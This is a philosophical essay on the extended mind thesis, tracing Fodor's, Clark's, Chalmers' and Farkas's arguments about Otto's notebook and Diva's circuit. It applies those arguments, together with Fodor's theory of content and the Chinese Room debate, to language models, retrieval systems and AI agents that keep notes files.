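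Fodor says that mental events are internal, but he could accept Diva's circuit too, so long as "internal" means something like "within the process of thought" and not "under the skull". He objected to the iPhone because its user has to consult it, not because it is silicon or external. Diva does not have to consult her circuit. It does what the damaged neurons did, as part of a process she experiences as doing a sum. If the neurons took part in her thinking without her having to interpret them, so does the circuit.

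Clark then replaces the circuit with a portable device that communicates wirelessly with Diva's brain. He says Fodor "seems to believe" that only direct wiring to the nervous system can connect a device in the right way. Clark is right that switching from wire to radio makes no difference, but the review doesn't support his reading of Fodor. Fodor never mentions wiring there, and the reason he gives for excluding iPhones is that they have no content of their own. His remark that mental events are internal doesn't support Clark's reading either, since a wired circuit outside the head is just as external as a wireless one.

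Clark next asks us to "gently alter the details" so that the device reaches Diva's brain through her sense organs, which he describes as "cheap way stations to the brain". He says the result is an extended mind of the kind he and Chalmers had in view. Fodor could accept the earlier cases and still reject this one. Suppose the device now shows the answer on a small screen. Diva has to look at the screen and read the digits, which mean what they do by convention. She is using a calculator, and the original question was whether a person who uses a calculator is thinking with it. Someone who accepted the wired and wireless circuits because Diva did not have to read them has no reason to accept this device.

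Clark's final case is meant to block that answer. He describes trials at the MIT Media Lab of "memory glasses" for people who have trouble recognising what they see. The glasses match a face, for example, to stored information and prompt the wearer with a name or a relationship. The prompt can be visible or flash by too quickly to notice. Clark reports that the unnoticed prompts also help, although the wearer does not consciously consult anything. He supposes that Fodor would accept the same prompting if it came through a wire into the brain, and argues that using the eyes instead cannot matter.

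The glasses show that information can arrive through the senses without the kind of looking up that Otto does, but not that the information in the glasses was part of the wearer's memory. A smell can bring back the name of an old friend, but the memory wasn't stored in the smell. Perhaps the flashed name merely helps the wearer's brain find a name it already contains. Fodor could say the same if the prompt came through a wire. To make the case closer to Otto's, the glasses would have to supply information that the wearer's brain had lost completely.

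### What Diva establishes

Farkas argues that Diva's case illustrates the claim that the physical basis of mental events can extend outside the body, while Otto's illustrates a different claim, that something can count as a belief even if it affects a person's conscious life and behaviour somewhat differently from ordinary beliefs. Diva divides "just as before", but Otto does not remember just as Inga does, since he has to look at a page and correct related entries himself. Farkas adds that Otto's case does not depend on space. If he instead consulted an immaterial spirit for the address, people who deny that he believes what is in his notebook would presumably also deny that he believes what the spirit is about to tell him, even though the spirit has no location.

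Farkas finds Diva's case persuasive, but thinks accepting it commits one to very little. Even Descartes, who held that the mind is not physical, could have accepted it, because he regarded the body as a machine and should not have minded adding a part. She cannot think of any important view that Fodor would have to give up. The case also causes trouble for Clark, who doubts that the machinery of consciousness extends beyond the brain. Farkas imagines Hera, who loses her hearing through brain damage and regains it through an external circuit. If Diva's circuit is part of her thinking, Hera's should be part of what produces her conscious experience of sound.

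Chalmers agreed with Farkas in 2018. He reports that Adams, Aizawa and Robert Rupert, who have opposed the extended mind thesis at greatest length, accept circuits like Diva's. He and Clark could therefore count their opponents as supporters, but he says this would be a little like the United States "declaring victory in Vietnam and going home". He also rejects limiting the thesis to existing technology, because it might then become true when someone released a new product. The philosopher Ned Block likes to say that the thesis was false when Clark and Chalmers wrote their paper in 1995 but smartphones have since made it true.

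Chalmers proposes instead a version of the thesis on which things outside a person can partly constitute her mental states and cognitive processes in virtue of her interacting with them through perception and action. Otto sees his notebook and writes in it, and the Tetris player sees the screen and presses the button, so both cases fit this version. Diva neither looks at her circuit nor does anything to it, so her case no longer supports the thesis, and Hera's no longer supports extended consciousness. When Clark moved Diva's device from the radio link to her sense organs, he made her interaction with it perceptual, a difference that Chalmers now thinks matters.

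An opponent should reply to this version with the objection that Chalmers considers by far the strongest. It holds that perception is where the world affects the mind and action is where the mind affects the world, so whatever comes before perception or after action is outside the mind. Otto's notebook is outside because he has to read it, while Diva's circuit is inside because it operates between what she perceives and what she does. The objection gives Fodor a reason to draw the mind's boundary exactly where he needs it, without relying on the skull or on any theory of content.

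In 1998 Clark and Chalmers tried to avoid this difficulty by saying that when Otto reads his notebook, the information flows within a single system, so he is not really perceiving anything. Chalmers now calls this a stretch, since Otto plainly sees the page. Their better reply used the example of the Terminator, the film robot who recalls information by having it displayed in his field of vision. They thought this unusual method of recall made little difference to whether he believed the information. But an opponent can insist that if the Terminator has to read the information, he did not believe it beforehand, and Chalmers admits in the foreword that common sense may support the opponent.

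Chalmers therefore prefers to reject perception and action as a boundary for belief, even if that means revising the ordinary idea of belief. If Otto's notebook entry explains his behaviour the way Inga's memory explains hers, Chalmers thinks the two belong together, whatever we call them. He does accept that boundary for consciousness, which he thinks requires information to be directly available for controlling what a person does. A stored belief only has to be available to consciousness, and Otto's entry becomes available when he reads it.

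The strength of this reply depends on how similar the two explanations are. Chalmers grants that they differ when we ask why Otto reached for the notebook, and Weiskopf's examples suggest that they also differ whenever Otto learns something that should have changed an old entry. A device that updated itself with everything its owner learned would remove the second difference but not the first, because its owner would still have to look at it.

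## Whether thinking needs a body or an environment, in people and in AI

Someone could agree with Fodor that notebooks are not parts of minds and still think that a mind needs a body. Some supporters of embodied cognition explain thought by what a creature can do. For them, having the concept of a cow partly means being able to recognise cows and deal with them. On this view, a computer that has never dealt with anything has no concepts. Fodor attacked such explanations in *LOT 2* (2008), the sequel to his book *The Language of Thought* (1975).

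### Skills and concepts

Fodor calls his target pragmatism and describes it as "perhaps the worst idea that philosophy ever had". According to Rives's (2009) review of Fodor's book *Lot 2*, the name covers several doctrines, including that knowing how to do things comes before knowing that something is the case, and that the mind's distinctive function is to guide action. Fodor holds instead that "knowing that is prior to knowing how".

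Fodor first argues that abilities are too coarse to explain thoughts. Every triangle has three sides, and every closed figure with three straight sides is a triangle, so a child who puts all the triangles in one pile has also put all the three-sided figures there. But thinking of a shape as having three angles is different from thinking of it as having three sides, since someone could wonder whether the two always go together. We can't tell from the pile which thought the child has. To say that she is sorting the shapes as triangles, we have to say that she is thinking of them as triangles. The ability therefore presupposes the thought and cannot explain it.

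A pragmatist could answer that these are two different abilities, because hiding a corner will confuse a child who counts corners but perhaps not one who counts sides. Fodor could then ask what makes it true that the first child is counting corners rather than something else that is present wherever corners are.

His other argument starts from the fact that thoughts have parts. Anyone who can think about brown things and about cows can think about brown cows, even if they have never done so before. Abilities to recognise things do not combine in this way. Suppose someone can recognise brown only under a bright lamp, and cows only by their outlines at dusk. She has both abilities but could not recognise a brown cow under any conditions, though she can still wonder whether brown cows exist.

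The two arguments are hard to reconcile. The first requires fine distinctions between thoughts, so that thinking about George Orwell differs from thinking about Eric Blair, although they were the same man. The second leads Fodor to say that a thought's content is only what it refers to, because he thinks reference is the only kind of meaning that combines in the right way. On that account, the two thoughts have the same content. Fodor spends a chapter on this problem and answers that the thoughts contain different symbols for the same man. Someone can have both symbols without realising that they refer to one person, much as they might have two entries for him in an address book.

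This answer makes the arguments consistent, but it changes what the first one shows. If the answer is right, sorting shapes as triangles requires using one mental symbol rather than another. A computer can easily have two symbols for the same thing, though it might lack symbols that refer to anything.

In a review of *LOT 2*, Mark Wilson objects that skills matter more to concepts than Fodor allows. A student learning about differentiable manifolds, a kind of mathematical space, may ask someone to sketch a few on a napkin so that she can reason from the pictures. She uses the textbook definition only to check her conclusions, and Wilson says some very good mathematicians never absorb the proper definitions. He thinks such reasoning reuses routines that our ancestors developed for tasks like finding their way.

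This is a good objection to the claim that knowing facts always comes first, but it does not show that concepts require a body. The student's skills are picturing and inferring, and Wilson himself models them on software. Programmers reuse a routine for predicting a cannonball's flight to calculate the sag of a rope.

### A couch that might be there

In the London Review of Books, Fodor also attacks the slogan that "the external world is its own best model". The roboticist Rodney Brooks popularized a version of it around 1990, when he proposed that robots should keep checking their surroundings instead of storing descriptions of them.

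Fodor's robot vacuum cleaner turns when it bumps into the couch, but it cannot turn because it thinks there may be a couch ahead. People's beliefs are often about things that are not there. A belief can be false, about the past, or conditional. "If there are clouds, there will be rain" can be true on a cloudless day. Nothing in a person's present surroundings could stand in for such beliefs. Fodor also says that the world is not about anything, so it cannot be a model even of itself.

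Fodor does not aim this criticism at Clark, whom he credits with noticing that inner models contain things the world does not. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) describes the brain as having a model that predicts what the senses will register. Both therefore hold that thinking needs inner representations, but they disagree about whether everything involved in thinking is inside the head.

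Fodor's discussion gives conditions that a robot would have to meet before it literally made decisions:

1. It has representations of how the world is and of how it would be if things were different.
2. These representations have original content.
3. They are inside the robot, where they can cause its behaviour without starting a regress.

Many robot vacuum cleaners now store a map of the rooms they clean. They can steer around a couch before touching it, and may still steer around that spot if someone has just moved the couch. They seem to meet the third condition and part of the first. Fodor would presumably say that the maps have only derived content, because engineers designed them to stand for floor plans. But he doesn't mention limbs or skill in any of his conditions.

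### The Chinese Room

In his 1980 reply to John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Fodor had considered what might give a machine original content. Searle's article introduced the thought experiment known as the Chinese Room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the characters he passes out are good answers. He does what a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to those of the brain.

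Fodor replied to Searle in *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he agreed that a machine does not have beliefs merely because it runs the same program as a brain. But he thought it might have them if the right causal connections linked it to the world, as they might in a robot.

Searle argued that connecting the Chinese room to a robot's sensors would not give the man inside understanding. If a video camera outside sent him rows of digits on a paper tape, he would have more symbols to work with but still could not tell what any of them meant. Fodor replied that a connection between symbols and the world is the wrong kind if it runs through a little man in the robot's head, but that other kinds might be right. He admitted that nobody knew which ones were, and later proposed asymmetric dependence as an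 answer.

In 1991 Fodor gave a different reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, holding that a machine runs a program only if its symbols directly cause what happens next, with nobody in between. The man in the room reads the symbols and then acts on them, so he is not running the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms of his argument, but it matches Fodor's complaint about Otto, who also has to read a symbol before it affects what he does. Neither complaint applies to an ordinary computer, because nobody reads the symbols inside it.

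Fodor requires causal links between symbols and the world, not bodily skill. His 1980 reply leaves open whether a camera fixed to a wall could provide those links.

### What Clark thinks machines lack

Early on, Clark also partly agreed with Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted in his book *Microcognition* that the program Searle had in mind knew nothing about restaurants, even though it answered questions about stories set in them. But he thought Searle was wrong to say the same of neural networks, because they have "variable and flexible substructures" that resemble what matters in brains and that programs following explicit rules lack. Language models are neural networks, so this early objection would not apply to them.

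In his 2024 essay, Clark compares ChatGPT, which learned to predict text, with brains, which on the theory he favours learn to predict signals from the senses. Brains do this in order to choose actions, so they also learn how their own actions will change what they sense. Someone who can act can therefore find out which correlations are causal. For example, Clark sees his cat and his furniture together all the time, but neither causes the other. When he treads on the cat's tail, he causes the wailing and scratching that follow.

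Clark says that words describe patterns of every kind and give AIs that learn from text "a real window onto our world". Words also record what people did and what happened next. But a model that only predicts text is like someone who has a huge library of past experiments and cannot do any of their own. *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which Clark co-wrote, argues that intervening in the world, and so testing one's model of it, is essential to developing genuine understanding.

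It is less clear why a thinker must do the experiments herself. Most people know that smoking causes cancer from hearing about other people's research. If text can teach a model what causes what, Clark needs another reason to think it cannot understand a sentence about a trodden-on cat. He says that acting anchors knowledge to the world, but his main reason is that acting teaches us about causes. He could reply that people who learn from reports have already learned what causes are by pushing and dropping things as children. That may be how people come to understand causes, but it does not show that there is no other way.

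Clark also lists differences that would remain even if AIs could act. People predict their own hunger and thirst in time to act on them, and these predictions matter because people's survival depends on them. People also share a culture and think of themselves as having beliefs that could be wrong. Clark does not think any of this is obviously out of reach for future AIs.

### What models can do without bodies

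The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2022 language models could write poems and computer programs and pass exams for entry to graduate school and legal practice. They have become far more capable since. In 2020 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti reported that GPT-3, an early language model, wrongly gave 50000 as the solution to x + 40000 = 100000. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, could not reproduce the mistake with a later version of ChatGPT. Language models now converse fluently without sensors or limbs, although the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had doubted that a machine could converse like a person without drawing on abilities to sense and move.

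Fodor doubted that computers could do everything people do, but not because they lack bodies. He thought computation was local, meaning that each step depends only on the symbols it operates on. But finding the best explanation of some facts can depend on how a hypothesis fits with everything else one believes. Language models now routinely make inferences of this sort, such as working out from an error report which of many files contains the fault. Either computation can do more than Fodor thought, or these models do not compute in his sense.

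None of this settles whether their states have original content. Searle granted that his room's answers were as good as a Chinese speaker's and still denied that it understood Chinese. Good performance does bear on Fodor's first condition. A model that can say what would happen if someone moved the couch presumably has an internal state that represents the couch in a different place, but whether that state meets the second condition is still open.

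### A model that has only read text

Fodor did not live to see today's language models, so we can only infer what his view implies about them. Training on text might give a model an internal state that becomes active when it processes text about dogs. Dogs would affect this state, because people see dogs and write about them. In this respect, the model would be better connected to the world than the brain in a vat that Putnam imagined in 1981, whose experiences all come from a computer. Putnam argued that such a brain could not think about brains or vats.

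Nobody put this state into the model to mean *dog*; it formed during training. Otto's notebook is different, because he writes "museum" in it to record something about a museum, and its content comes from his thoughts. If derived content has to come from a convention, as Aizawa suggests, or from an intention, as Fodor suggests, it is not obvious how the state could get it from the writers' thoughts.

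It is harder to show that the state means *dog* and not merely the word "dog". According to asymmetric dependence, other things cause a symbol only because the thing it is about does. Dogs affect the model only through words, so if words stopped activating the state, dogs would no longer affect it. But if dogs suddenly stopped prompting people to write, the word "dog" would still activate it. The theory therefore seems to imply that the state is about the word "dog".

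A similar problem arises for people, since they see dogs only by way of light. *LOT 2* offers a solution. Suppose a thinker has the thought SNAKE, and a duplicate of her three feet to her right has it too. Different light reaches each of them, but the two chains of causes meet at the snake, so the symbol refers to the snake. This test gives no clear answer for something that only reads, such as a language model. If two copies of the model read different people's reports of the same snake, the chains meet at the snake, but if they read the same report, the chains already meet at the report.

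Fodor allowed that people can think about things that only others can identify. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can think about elms by relying on botanists, and in *The Elm and the Expert* he treats this as using experts as instruments. On the theory in *LOT 2*, as Rives explains, a basic concept gets its meaning from its relation to the world and not from its relations to other concepts. So Fodor could not easily say that relying on experts works for her, and not for a language model, because she has seen many other trees and has concepts of them.

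In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including causal theories such as Fodor's. Philosophers have not agreed on any of these theories, so the argument does not prove that the models have original content, but it does make it hard to deny them such content merely because they have no bodies. Goldstein and Levinstein also examine the separate question of whether the models are disposed to act as beliefs and desires would lead us to expect.

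Clark says that such a model has a real but second-hand view of the world, and that it lacks the grounding in action that he thinks people need to understand what they read.

### A model with cameras

Fodor's view applies more easily to a model that also receives images from cameras. A dog in front of the camera can activate the same state as the word "dog", and no person has to recognise the dog first. Fodor seems to have had this sort of connection in mind in 1980. The model probably learned from pictures that people had labelled, but children also learn what to call dogs from adults, and asymmetric dependence concerns only how the causes are related now, not how they came to be related that way. The general objections to the theory still apply, but no more strongly to the model than to a brain.

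Clark would probably be less impressed. He discusses both AIs that learn from images and AIs that learn from text, and complains that neither kind acts. A camera that records whatever passes in front of it gives an AI more to predict, but no way to intervene.

### An agent with a notes file

Smart and colleagues compare Otto with a system they built called Digital Andy, which uses an OpenAI language model to answer questions as Clark would. They divided 58 of Clark's publications into 7,931 passages, most a paragraph long, and stored the passages in a database. When someone asks a question, a separate program can find the 20 passages closest to it in meaning and send them to the model along with the question.

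Without the database, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. With the database, it correctly described the man with the notebook. But it also answered correctly without the database when Smart and colleagues told it to impersonate Clark, so it must have learned about Otto in training. Otto, by contrast, presumably has no memory of the address in his brain. Smart and colleagues do not think this difference matters, provided that the model actually uses the passages from the database. Inga could also rely on a notebook for an address she remembers.

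Smart and colleagues are more concerned that a separate program does the looking up. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model just receives the passages. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although a footnote attributes this view to Smart and says that not all the authors agree. The objection does not apply to AI agents that decide when to search the web or use another program, and Smart and colleagues leave open whether such agents could have extended minds. They suggest that anyone who doubts that language models think can speak of extended computation instead.

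An agent that keeps its own notes file is closer to Otto than Digital Andy is, because it writes the entries and decides when to read them. If the file is always available and the agent normally trusts it, Clark's conditions seem to support counting the file as part of the system that does the agent's thinking, if the agent thinks at all. The objections to Otto's notebook also apply, since the agent has to read the file, and an outdated entry stays there until the agent changes it. Fodor could add that the file does not help give the agent a mind. If the model has no thoughts of its own, its notes mean something only because people use those words.

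In 2024 Clark wrote that AIs had "no practical abilities to intervene on the world" and so could not test their own models of it. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is testing what it expected, and developers now train AIs on the results of such attempts. Clark had said that AIs that acted and learned from the effects would start to gain something closer to people's grip on the world. By that standard, today's agents have gained some of that grip, at least on files and programs. They still have no hunger or thirst, and Pezzulo and colleagues contrast AI models with the models in living things, which control the actions that keep an organism alive. But Clark's essay does not argue that an AI needs to have bodily needs to understand what deleting a file means.
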